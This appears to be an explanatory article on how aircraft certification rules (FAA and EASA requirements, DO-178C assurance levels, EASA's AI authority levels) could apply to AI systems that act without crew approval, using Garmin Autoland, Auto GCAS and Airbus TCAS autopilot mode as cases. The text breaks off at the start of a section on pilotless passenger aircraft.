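# Can Aircraft and Spacecraft Certification Accommodate AI That Acts Without Human Approval?

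## What does certification establish, and what is an AI agent?

Aircraft certification is the process by which a government authority determines that an aircraft is safe to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) shares the work with national authorities in the European Union. Both agencies check aircraft against written requirements. Engineers state what each function must do, show how the design does it, and test that the finished product behaves as stated. An aircraft is airworthy if it conforms to its approved design and is safe to fly. Researchers and manufacturers now propose to put artificial intelligence (AI) into aircraft and spacecraft, including AI that would choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one.

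Some aircraft in service can already do something close to this with conventional automation. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 twin turboprop left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025), from the trade news service AIN, gives the operator's account. The cabin lost pressure as the aeroplane climbed through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on oxygen masks. When the cabin altitude passed a set limit, two systems from the avionics company Garmin engaged automatically: a mode that takes the aeroplane down to thicker air, and Autoland, which can finish a flight without a pilot. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, flew there, sent radio messages along the way and landed.

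The pilots were awake throughout. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that they deliberately left the system in control as a "conservative judgment", although its automatic messages reported them incapacitated. The FAA's statement, quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), adds only that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control and that the system "was activated". People were therefore still in charge of the flight, but neither pilot picked the airport or was prompted to. They could have taken back control and chose not to. Much of the argument about AI in aircraft concerns the difference between being able to veto a diversion and having to approve it before it starts.

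### The approvals an aircraft needs

An aeroplane needs several approvals to fly legally. The authority issues a type certificate to the manufacturer after checking the design against the airworthiness rules. The manufacturer then needs a production approval, for which the authority examines the factory and its quality system and accepts that the aeroplanes it builds will match the design. Each aeroplane also gets its own airworthiness certificate, which remains valid only while the owner maintains the aeroplane to the approved design. Operational approval covers who flies the aircraft and for what purpose. An airline needs an operator's certificate, and extra permissions for operations such as landing in very poor visibility.

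The King Air went through most of this chain over four decades. King Air Magazine reports that the aircraft was built in 1984 and that Blackhawk Aerospace installed Autoland in February 2025. A change of that size to an existing design needs its own design approval, called a supplemental type certificate. The December flight carried no paying passengers and came under Part 91, the FAA's general operating rules, so it needed no airline certificate.

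In Europe, EASA approves most aircraft designs, while national authorities issue most of the airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft and the certificates for operators. When EASA proposes a rule change, it lists holders of design approvals and holders of production approvals as separate affected parties, alongside separate regulations for aircrew, air traffic controllers and aerodromes. An authority could accept the design of an AI system that flies without a pilot's consent, but an airline would still not have permission to use it in place of a pilot, because the rules on crew are in a separate regulation.

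Civil authorities issue type certificates for aircraft designs, but none certifies that a spacecraft is spaceworthy, meaning fit for its mission. They license launches and re-entries, usually for a particular operation, and space agencies accept spacecraft for their own missions.

### From a hazard to an assurance level

The central safety rule for aircraft systems is that the more harm a failure would do, the less likely it must be. Under the FAA's *Equipment, systems, and installations* (2016), the rule for small aeroplanes, the applicant must show that each catastrophic failure condition is extremely improbable, each hazardous one extremely remote and each major one remote. Large aeroplanes have a parallel rule, whose terms the FAA defines in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A failure condition is an effect on the aeroplane or the people in and around it, whichever part caused it,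 and the assessment must account for the phase of flight, the weather and other outside events.

For large aeroplanes the classes, the usual numbers and the development assurance levels (DALs) line up as follows.

| Severity | Effect | Probability term | Upper limit per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
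| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew too burdened to rely on; or a few deaths or serious injuries | Extremely remote | 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | Remote | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin, well within the crew's abilities | Probable | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None | None | E |

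The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a calculation with round numbers. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an overall objective of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours. It assumes that a large aeroplane has about 100 failure conditions that could kill and divides the allowance equally among them, which gives each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. If a type has 1,000 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 90 million hours, and a failure condition exactly at the limit would be expected to occur 0.09 times. This fits the FAA's wording, in which an extremely improbable condition is one that nobody anticipates in the whole life of all aeroplanes of the type. The FAA accepts looser limits for smaller aeroplanes.

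A simplified example is the function that steers a large aeroplane down the last 200 feet to the runway. Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they ask what happens if the function fails and leave the cause for later. If the steering drops out at 200 feet and a warning sounds, two alert pilots climb away and try again. Their workload rises and their safety margins shrink, so the condition is probably major. If the steering instead goes wrong with no warning and puts the aeroplane into the ground short of the runway, the condition is catastrophic.

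The silent error must therefore occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The FAA also requires designers to assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and no such failure may be catastrophic. So they fit two channels that each compute the steering command, with a comparison that disconnects the system when the two disagree. If each channel goes wrong once in 100,000 hours, and the two fail independently, both go wrong in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰), a tenth of the permitted rate. The multiplication is valid only if the channels share nothing that could make both fail, and the FAA counts any set of failures as one failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

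This calculation doesn't work for software. Two copies of a program with the same mistake will issue the same wrong command at the same moment, so comparing them will reveal no disagreement, and nobody has a good way to assign an hourly rate to a mistake in a requirement. The FAA's answer is development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The FAA traces this approach to a concern that one of its advisory working groups raised in 1998, that methods built for simple systems might not cover highly integrated, software-based ones. A function's worst failure condition determines its development assurance level (DAL), which sets how much of this work it needs. The steering function is Level A, which requires the fullest set of requirements, reviews and tests,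 much of it under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software. ARP4754, the industry's recommended practice for developing aircraft systems, allows lower levels for individual parts where independent parts back each other up.

Level A thus shows that people followed a demanding process, but it includes no measured failure rate for the software. The authority infers from the process that dangerous mistakes are unlikely to remain. This inference has a good record in airliners, but it depends on having requirements to trace and check.

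The example also depends on the two alert pilots. The FAA's descriptions of major and hazardous failures depend on what the crew can still cope with. With no crew, or only an unconscious pilot, the announced dropout at 200 feet becomes as deadly as the silent error. Its class moves from major to catastrophic, and the probability target becomes 10,000 times stricter, even though the software is the same. Any system that acts without a person able to step in faces this stricter requirement, whether or not it contains AI.

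A certificate establishes that a design meets requirements that people wrote, with confidence scaled to the harm that a failure could do. The FAA's circular on these methods is not binding. It describes one acceptable means of compliance, and an applicant may propose another, which matters for any technology that the usual methods do not fit. The usual methods were available for Autoland, which selected its airport, in the operator's words, "per Garmin criteria". Because people had written those criteria down, the authority could approve them in advance along with the design, and nobody had to approve the choice of Rocky Mountain Metropolitan on the day.

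### Authority and specification

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, then chooses and carries out the steps towards it on its own. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the user hands to the machine. The agents they discuss are built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can use software tools, recruit other AI systems and act directly on the outside world. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, stores the result in memory and repeats until a stopping condition is met. An error in one cycle can carry into the next, and unlike traditional automation, such an agent can devise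 new sequences of actions.

These descriptions combine two properties that certification needs to separate. The first is authority, which EASA's March 2024 concept paper defines as the ability to make decisions without needing approval from the other member of a human–machine pair. The second is specification, meaning how far people wrote down the system's behaviour before it went into service. The literature often links the two. *UAVs Meet Agentic AI* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025), a survey of drones, contrasts traditional craft, which follow scripted logic and need a human in the loop, with agentic ones, which reason, adapt and fly with minimal supervision. Many drones fit one description or the other, but Autoland fits neither, because it follows criteria set by its makers and can finish a flight with nobody at the controls.

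A conventional autopilot has considerable authority within narrow bounds. It moves the control surfaces many times a second without a pilot approving each movement, though a pilot selects the mode and can disconnect it. It is also among the most fully specified systems, because engineers wrote out the control laws and the conditions for changing modes.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning can have the same authority over the same surfaces. Its developers let it practise, usually in simulation, and reward or penalise the results until its behaviour improves. They write the reward and the limits on its outputs, but its responses come from training, and no document states what it should do in each situation.

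A vision network that finds the runway in a camera image is just as hard to specify, since nobody can write down what every runway looks like in every light. Its authority depends on what its output is connected to. If it draws a box on a display and the pilot decides how to use it, the network only advises. The same network's mistakes move the aeroplane if its output goes to the autopilot.

A language-model agent's authority depends even more on what it is connected to. An agent that drafts a diversion plan for a dispatcher to accept or reject has almost no authority. The same model would have more authority than any autopilot if it had access to the flight controls and an instruction to land the aircraft safely. In either role, it is the least specified of the four systems. The vision network outputs a position and the trained controller outputs a deflection, and engineers can bound both.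 An agent that chooses its own sequence of steps has no fixed kind of output unless its designers impose one.

EASA classifies AI applications by authority, the first scale. The table combines the sub-levels from its 2024 paper with Level 0 as EASA (2026) described it to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

| EASA level | What the AI system does | Authority left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | The system takes no part in decisions |
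| 1A | Helps a person to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps a person to decide | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically; the person directs it and can check every decision | Full |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself under supervision and shares tasks with the person | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the person can override it when an alert calls for it | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None |

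In EASA's examples, an automatic landing that the pilot can interrupt is Level 2A, and a virtual co-pilot that divides tasks with a human one is Level 2B. A drone in a fleet whose remote operator steps in only after an alert is Level 3A. In June 2026, EASA extended its draft guidance to Level 3, where the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). A system's highest capability determines its level, which does not change with circumstances.

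The 2024 scheme covers only systems with a machine-learning component. If Autoland contains none, it has no EASA level, although it can do what a Level 3 system does. If it did contain one, it would probably rank as Level 3, even on a flight like the one in December, with two capable pilots watching. The level therefore reflects a system's authority, but only systems with a learned component receive one.

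None of these levels removes human responsibility. At Level 2, EASA keeps the human user accountable throughout the operation. At Level 3, it expects the transfer of authority to affect who is accountable, and one of the questions it offers other authorities is who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. A law can assign responsibility to the company that holds the design approval, the operator, or the pilot in command, who has legal responsibility and final authority for a flight. Reed and colleagues see a difficulty because legal responsibility for an agent or a machine usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen the failure and guarded against it. That is harder to show when less of the system's behaviour has been documented. They conclude that regulators can still hold companies to account, but that basing this accountability on human foresight may become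 unworkable.

The question for certification is whether an authority can accept a system when no person approves its individual actions and no written rule, approved beforehand, fixes what those actions will be. Someone will still be accountable for the system. Autoland acts without a person approving each action, but it follows written rules approved beforehand. No such rules fix the output of a vision network that advises a pilot, but the pilot decides whether to act on it. An AI agent with access to the controls has neither a person approving its actions nor a written rule fixing them.

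## Do the present rules forbid software that is not deterministic?

Engineers who doubt that AI can pass certification often argue that the standards demand determinism and AI lacks it. *UAM Testing*, an article by the avionics training and consulting company AFuzion, is a typical example. It describes determinism as proof that the same inputs give the same outputs every time, and concludes that safety-critical standards "REQUIRE" it.

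The main binding rules on aircraft systems do not require software to behave repeatably, though some guidance calls for it. Certification does depend on a complete written account of what the software should do. The claim that the rules forbid non-deterministic software confuses this requirement with repeatability, but a program can be perfectly repeatable without such an account.

### The wording of the rules

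The central American rule for systems on large aeroplanes, section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, does not mention software or contain the word "deterministic", and neither does its companion, section 25.1301. The FAA (2024) rewrote section 25.1309 in August 2024. It requires equipment that the aeroplane needs, or whose improper functioning would reduce safety, to "perform as intended under the airplane operating and environmental conditions", and other equipment must not interfere with it. The rule also limits the probability of failure conditions and requires timely information for the crew about unsafe conditions, as well as maintenance checks. Section 25.1301 requires each item to suit "its intended function".

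EASA's counterpart, CS 25.1309, is close to the American text, and the FAA wrote parts of its 2024 revision to match the European rule. An older European wording, which the FAA reprinted in *JAR 25.1309* (2022), requires essential equipment to perform its "intended functions under any foreseeable operating conditions".

The rules repeatedly use the word "intended". Nobody can judge whether equipment performs as intended until the applicant has stated what it is intended to do, and the rules leave open how detailed that statement must be. In practice, it is very detailed. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a NASA-funded study, describes current processes as based on the idea that people must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation.

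The guidance below the rules gives the details. The FAA's circular on section 25.1309 advises developers of complex systems to identify all requirements and validate that they are complete and correct. ARP4754B, the latest edition of ARP4754, has engineers define what the aircraft must do, turn that into requirements, check that these are the right ones, and then check that the design meets them. The FAA still formally recognizes the previous edition, ARP4754A, according to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, while EASA issued guidance on the new one in December 2024. ARP4761A supplies the methods for the accompanying safety assessment, such as the functional hazard assessment described earlier. Under these practices, a requirement counts as valid only if someone has a way to verify it.

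### How DO-178C works

DO-178C, published in 2011, sets objectives for airborne software and specifies the evidence each one needs. Level A software has 71 objectives, Level B 69, Level C 62, Level D 26 and Level E none.

The work starts with requirements. A system requirement might be that the aeroplane touches down gently. Engineers turn it into a high-level software requirement, such as to command a tenth of a degree nose-up for every foot below 50 feet and nothing above that height. They then write low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from directly and cover matters such as number formats and what to do when the height reading is missing.

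Next they must trace every system requirement forward to software requirements, code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) points out that code with no requirement behind it is a certification finding even if it works correctly.

Testers then write tests from the requirements, with the expected answer fixed in advance. For example, the command should be 0 degrees at 60 feet, 1 degree at 40 feet and 4 degrees at 10 feet. They also try abnormal inputs, such as a negative height. Repeatability matters because a test that passes today and fails tomorrow on the same input is poor evidence.

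Finally, testers measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. Level C requires the tests to run every statement. Level B also requires them to take every decision both ways. Level A also requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself. A gap in coverage points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. In hand-written software, this is a good way to find behaviour that nobody asked for, because extra behaviour usually needs an extra branch.

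None of this work produces a failure rate. Engineers can calculate a pump's failure rate by running a batch of pumps until some wear out. A program doesn't wear out. It goes wrong every time it receives certain inputs, and only then, so its failure rate is the rate at which aircraft meet those inputs, which nobody can know for a mistake that nobody has found. The FAA's definitions accordingly separate errors from failures, though an error may cause a failure. Developers used to find errors in simple systems by testing everything. The FAA considers this impossible for complex systems whose states can't all be determined, and impractical for those that would need too many tests, which is why it uses assurance levels.

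Machine learning fits these rules badly because developers naturally write requirements for a trained network as error rates, and DO-178C gives no credit for them. For example, the small network in *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024), built to recognise lamps plugged into an avionics computer, was required to miss fewer than 1% of faulty lamps. That rate is also far above the limits for serious failures.

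### Three meanings of "non-deterministic"

Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) tried to define "deterministic" for software that changes its own behaviour in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the FAA. They dropped the word from the rest of the report as too complex and wrote about understanding, predictability and verification instead. People who use the word may have any of three complaints in mind.

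In one sense of the word, software is non-deterministic if the same input, with the system in the same state, can give different results. A neural network frozen after training is deterministic in this sense, because its weights no longer change and, on an ordinary processor, the same input produces the same answer every time.

The output can also be repeatable but hard to predict. The frozen network gives the same answer each time it processes the same image, but no engineer can look at a million weights (the numbers set by training) and tell what answer it will give for an image it has never processed.

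The remaining complaint is that nobody specified the behaviour, so there is no agreed right answer to compare the output with. Ordinary software can also have this defect when a requirement is missing.

| System | Same output for same input and state? | Predictable for a new input? | Specified in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional autopilot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen runway-vision network | Yes, if the hardware is controlled | Only by running it | Partly, through labelled examples |
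| Controller that keeps learning in flight | Yes, if "state" includes all it has learned | Only with its full learning history | Its goal and its limits |
| Language-model agent with sampling | No | No | Its goal, in general terms |

Sampling is the usual reason a language model's output varies. The model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the program around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Zietsman notes that even a fixed model can therefore give different outputs for identical inputs. Designers can remove this variation by always taking the most probable fragment, or by storing the random numbers so that they can replay a run.

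Software is harder to make deterministic on parallel hardware. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) explains that programs on different cores of one chip compete for memory, and that the chip may delay or reorder their requests. The order of operations can change an answer because computers round. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1000 and −1000 and then 0.4, it gets 0.4. If it adds −1000 and 0.4 first, it rounds −999.6 to −1000, and adding 1000 gives 0. A neural network adds thousands of numbers for each output, often on many cores at once. A tiny difference in the sums can change which of two nearly tied words a language model picks, and a different word may lead an agent to take a different action.

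The claim about determinism has some written support in the guidance on multi-core chips. If an applicant wants features beyond the guidance, such as moving programs between cores in flight, the FAA expects an explanation of how "determinism is still guaranteed". The guidance isn't binding and covers only Levels A to C. Like EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors (MCPs)* (2022), it defines determinism loosely, as the ability to produce a predictable outcome, within a specific time and with repeatability. Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, explains that nobody can demonstrate determinism on a multi-core chip under DO-178C's definition, so the authorities took one from DO-297, a standard for computers that host several aircraft functions. The authorities accept variation within proven bounds, but applicants must find the ways in which programs can disturb each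 other, limit the effects, and show that every program still finishes in time.

### A faulty network that passes its tests

Suppose a manufacturer replaces the flare software with a small trained network. It takes the height *h* in feet and returns a nose-up command in degrees. It has four internal units, each of which computes a sum and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero otherwise. After training, it computes:

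command = 0.1 × max(0, 50 − h) − 2 × max(0, h − 20) + 4 × max(0, h − 22) − 2 × max(0, h − 24)

| Height (feet) | Required command | Network's command |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 22 | 2.8 | −1.2 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The code for this network is a loop with a single decision, which checks whether the sum is negative. At 10 feet the first unit's sum is positive and the other three are negative, so one test runs every statement and takes the decision both ways. The decision has only one condition, so the test also meets the Level A measure. Tests at 40 and 60 feet also pass. The tests at 10 and 60 feet are enough to meet even a stricter measure, which requires every unit to be both on and off at some point.

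The network nevertheless pushes the nose down at 22 feet instead of raising it by almost three degrees, as it should. It does this every time, so it is strictly deterministic.

In hand-written code, the same fault would need a branch such as "if the height is between 20 and 24 feet". The tests at 10, 40 and 60 feet would never enter that branch, so the coverage report would list it and someone would ask which requirement it came from. In the network, the fault lies in the weights, and every test uses all of them whether or not it exposes the fault. With one input and four units, an engineer could still find the fault by testing the network at every foot of height. Ten inputs with 100 possible values each would give 10²⁰ combinations, and a camera image has many thousands of inputs.

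Luettig and colleagues encountered this with real hardware. Their classifier identified the colour of an LED lamp from how its voltage changed with current. A script exported the weights as data, and the functions that used them were ordinary code under DO-178C. The classifier was right on all its training and validation data. Given readings from electric motors and empty sockets, it was wrong every time, mostly with 100% confidence. On artificially aged lamps it was right in 83.3% of cases. A second network, meant to screen out unfamiliar inputs, rejected the motors but accepted a different type of green lamp that behaved electrically like a blue one.

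Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in 2016 that software with learned behaviour needs some equivalent of structural coverage, and that none was known. In 2024, Luettig and colleagues still listed the lack of a way to measure whether test data is sufficient as a gap in their safety argument.

### Machine learning under the existing standards

Standards bodies recognized early that existing standards were a poor match for machine learning. In *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021), a "statement of concerns", SAE International's AI committee reviewed the standards for airborne and ground-based aerospace software, hardware and systems. It assessed whether they were compatible with typical machine learning development and set out what a new standard would have to provide. That standard, ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe), replaces part of the tracing with evidence about data and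 training.

Luettig and colleagues later made their own comparison across system safety, software and hardware. They concluded that the existing standards do not apply directly, because data specify the behaviour, the models are uncertain, and a reviewer learns little from inspecting the inside of a network. Low-level requirements are the hardest to apply, since a programmer can write the flare function from a paragraph of text but cannot derive a network's weights that way.

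Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional development assurance up to Level C for selected applications, including a classifier that reads runway signs. They write that standard methods are insufficient above Level C.

The demonstrations stop where DO-178C's graded requirements would lead us to expect. Level D requires neither low-level requirements nor structural coverage, so the objectives least suited to networks do not apply. Level C adds both, but its coverage measure is easy to meet for a network. The demonstrations are good evidence that a disciplined team can produce the required documents for a function whose failure would be major at worst, but weaker evidence that those documents would reveal a fault like the one at 22 feet.

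Christensen and colleagues also describe how a network can do a far more critical job. A new family of collision-avoidance systems chooses its advice from a table that lists the best manoeuvre for each situation. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. The team trained networks to reproduce simplified open-source versions of the table, then checked every entry. The networks matched at least 97% of them. The team put the rest in a small lookup table that the system checks first, so the combined output is correct at every point of the original table. The system for turns shrank almost a thousandfold, and the one for climbs and descents shrank more than tenfold.

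That network is as opaque as any other, but this matters little because the table gives the right answer for every entry and a computer can check them all, though not the situations that fall between entries. The method therefore works only where a full list of right answers already exists, which rules out camera images of runways.

### What an agent adds

The collision-avoidance system for turns can give five pieces of advice, and the sign classifier chooses from a fixed set of signs. An AI agent need not have such a list. For example, an agent told to get everyone on board safely to the ground after a loss of cabin pressure might have 20 tools for tasks such as reading the weather, calling air traffic control, changing the route and switching electrical loads. If it uses one tool at each of ten steps, there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible sequences, not counting the different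 inputs it could give each tool.

Each tool an agent uses can have requirements, code and tests in the normal way, but the sequences in which it uses them cannot, and those sequences contain most of what the agent does. By the logic of DO-178C, a step with no requirement behind it is extraneous, but buyers would want an agent because it can come up with steps that its designers did not think of. Designers can shorten the list of tools or fix the order of steps, but each restriction brings the agent closer to conventional automation like Autoland.

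The general goal also causes trouble. If the intention is "get everyone safely to the ground", then any sequence of actions that ends in a safe landing performs as intended, and testers can judge it only afterwards. They have no expected result for the intermediate steps. For example, two experienced captains might disagree about whether to choose the nearer airport with the worse weather.

Wilkinson and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem with flight controllers that keep adjusting themselves, because testers could not work out the expected output without knowing exactly what the controller had learned. They wrote requirements for properties that must hold whatever the controller learns: it must remain stable, settle within a set time, and keep its learned values within a range that engineers can verify. Control theory defines those properties mathematically, but there are no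 comparable definitions for deciding where to divert.

The hazard assessment is also affected, because it starts from a list of functions. If the list is incomplete, so is the set of failure conditions, and the assurance level based on that set is poorly supported. An applicant could avoid this by assuming that the agent may do anything its tools permit, at the worst possible moment. For an agent with access to the flight controls, that assumption leads to Level A.

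Zietsman proposes requiring completeness of the agent's instructions instead of the agent itself. The system prompt, the standing text that tells a language model how to behave, is a fixed document, so reviewers can examine it even if the agent's behaviour varies. He observes that developers can currently deploy an agent whose prompt does not define when the task is finished, how anyone will check the result, what the agent may refuse, or when the instructions expire. His companion study found that 37% of such documents fell below a quality threshold, though he set the threshold himself and is promoting his own framework for meeting it. Reviewing prompts this way would catch careless instructions but would not show that the model follows them, which is the link DO-178C makes between a requirement and the code.

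### Room for other methods

Some people in the field think the present rules are already flexible enough. The old version of section 25.1309 required applicants to show compliance by analysis and appropriate testing. The FAA deleted that paragraph in 2024, explaining that the rule is "a performance-based regulation" and that methods belong in guidance, where manufacturers have more flexibility. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly concluded that applicants could win approval for adaptive software within the current framework, with no major change, if they relied less on testing and more on mathematical analysis and an explicit safety argument. They added that some of the necessary tools did not yet exist.

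The computer scientist John Rushby makes a related case in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. He argues that standards draw on long experience and set a solid minimum, but that they change slowly and can obstruct new designs. They can also be too lenient. Because a standard's reasoning is implicit, nobody may notice when a system meets every objective but the objectives do not suit it. The flare network is a small example, since an explicit argument written for that system would have to explain why three tests were enough, and no such explanation is available.

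This reading of the law is correct. The FAA can accept a method other than DO-178C without changing a rule, and it settles such questions project by project, in documents called issue papers. It has also accepted that it will need other methods. On its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, last updated in July 2024, the FAA warns that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

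Applicants may choose their method, but they must meet the same requirements. A catastrophic failure must still be extremely improbable, and the equipment must perform as intended. For the collision-avoidance network, "as intended" means agreeing with a table, while for a self-adjusting controller it can mean staying stable within set limits. An applicant with an agent would need a definition that the FAA could check before the flight. "Land safely" does not meet that need because it can be checked only afterward.

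## Which aircraft systems already act without asking the crew, and who answers for them?

Aircraft systems were acting without a person approving each action long before anyone proposed using AI agents. The table lists four systems that authorities have accepted. It also includes MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX that contributed to two crashes in which 346 people died.

| System | What triggers it | What it may do | Can a person stop it? | How it won approval |
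|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS (F-16 fighter) | Predicted crash into the ground | Roll upright and pull up | Yes, with a switch or a hard push on the stick | US Air Force flight tests |
| Autopilot-flown collision avoidance (Airbus) | Advisory to climb or descend away from another aircraft | Fly that manoeuvre | Yes, at any time | EASA approval on the A380, 2009 |
| Garmin Autoland | Button, or no response from the pilot | Choose an airport, fly there, land | Yes, by disconnecting all of it | FAA and EASA approval, 2020, for incapacitated pilots |
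| EHang EH216-S | A flight plan that the remote crew selects | Fly the plan and avoid hazards | Yes, while the radio link works | Chinese special conditions and type certificate, 2023 |
| MCAS (737 MAX, original version) | High reading from one sensor | Push the nose down, repeatedly | Yes, if the crew identified the problem | FAA certification, with its failure rated "major" |

### Avoiding the ground and other aircraft

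The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts a fighter's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is close, it prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 G and hands back control. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 G and fell from more than three miles to below 4,400 feet. The system pulled his F-16 out of the dive less than four seconds before impact, which it could not have done if it had needed his consent.

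The engineers required Auto GCAS, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot's flying, and to prevent collisions. That order makes sense for a system added to an aircraft that already flies without it. If the system misses a dive, the pilot is no worse off than before, but if it takes the controls during a low attack run, it could cause an accident.

Pilots insisted on final authority over the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), so the test team at first let them override everything. *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, quotes the engineer Mark Skoog as saying that an override of 0.3 seconds in the wrong direction could lose hundreds of feet of height. The team therefore locked out roll and yaw commands during a recovery, but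 a pilot can still pull harder, or switch the system off with a paddle on the stick or a 19-pound push.

The Air Force accepted the system for its own aircraft largely on flight-test evidence. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, and Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* puts the total for the 2010 project above 2,000. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 in-service incidents.

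Airliners have a milder version of this arrangement. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft and, when one comes too close, issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. Pilots used to disconnect the autopilot and follow the advisory by hand. According to Airbus, crews sometimes failed to follow it, or manoeuvred too weakly or too hard, so the company built a mode in which the autopilot flies the manoeuvre. FlightGlobal reported that EASA had approved the mode on the A380, and a news item copied in the forum thread *AirBus Auto Pilot Mod* dates the approval to August 2009. According to the reference article *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, every A350 and A380 now has the mode, as does every A320-family aircraft built since February 2017.

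If the autopilot is engaged and the crew does nothing, the aircraft now avoids the traffic, where before it would have stayed on course. The pilot can still override the manoeuvre. After the "clear of conflict" message, the aircraft returns to the altitude the crew had selected, according to *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, a position paper from IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations. IFALPA also asked for a version that pilots can fly by hand, with the same guidance on their displays.

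### Autoland and the assumption of an unconscious pilot

Garmin's Autoland makes far more decisions. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three ways it can start. Someone can press the button. The system can also start it if it detects erratic flying, steadies the aircraft and gets no response from the pilot, or if the pilot doesn't respond after an automatic emergency descent. Autoland then looks for an airport with a satellite-based approach, weighing weather, wind and runway length. Franklin's EASA article *Emergency Autoland* (2021) gives the usual search radius as 200 nautical miles.

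Garmin's automatic landing system does not read the notices that tell pilots a runway has closed. It has no connection to TCAS, does not follow instructions from air traffic control, and may land against the flow of other traffic. The Air Current adds that Garmin did not program it to abandon a bad landing and try again.

Regulators could accept these gaps because they assumed the pilot was already incapacitated. Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that a flight whose crew has passed out already has a very low chance of ending well. Garmin therefore argued that Autoland need not meet the one-in-a-billion standard for systems that land airliners in fog, which require duplicated or triplicated equipment. The FAA and EASA generally agreed. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would say which requirements they had relaxed or what development assurance level the software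 has.

An example with invented numbers shows why the assumption matters. Suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours, and Autoland fails in one landing out of a thousand. Both would happen together once in a billion hours (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹). If healthy crews used Autoland at the end of every one-hour flight, it would fail once in a thousand hours, a million times as often, and the pilots would have to catch each failure.

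Both pilots were conscious when Autoland took control of their King Air over Colorado in December 2025, although the FAA-approved flight manual supplement for the aircraft limits the system to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation". If the system worked as the FAA describes, they gave no input when it checked for a response. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) prints the operator's statement, which gives the crew's reasons for leaving Autoland on, including icing, mountains, cloud and the system's all-or-nothing design. The pilots could talk only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled the whole landing. The manual supplement describes Autoland only in outline and did not tell them that the system could not go around.

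Straub said that Garmin was learning from the event, and the FAA said it was investigating. More than 2,500 aircraft now carry the system (AVweb, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, 2026), but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026), published the same month, counted only one recorded real-world activation. One successful landing, with two pilots ready to take over, is too little to establish a service record.

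OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025), an entry in an international log of AI incidents, classifies Autoland as an AI system. The Air Current calls Autoland deterministic and its method of picking airports explainable.

### A passenger aircraft with no pilot aboard

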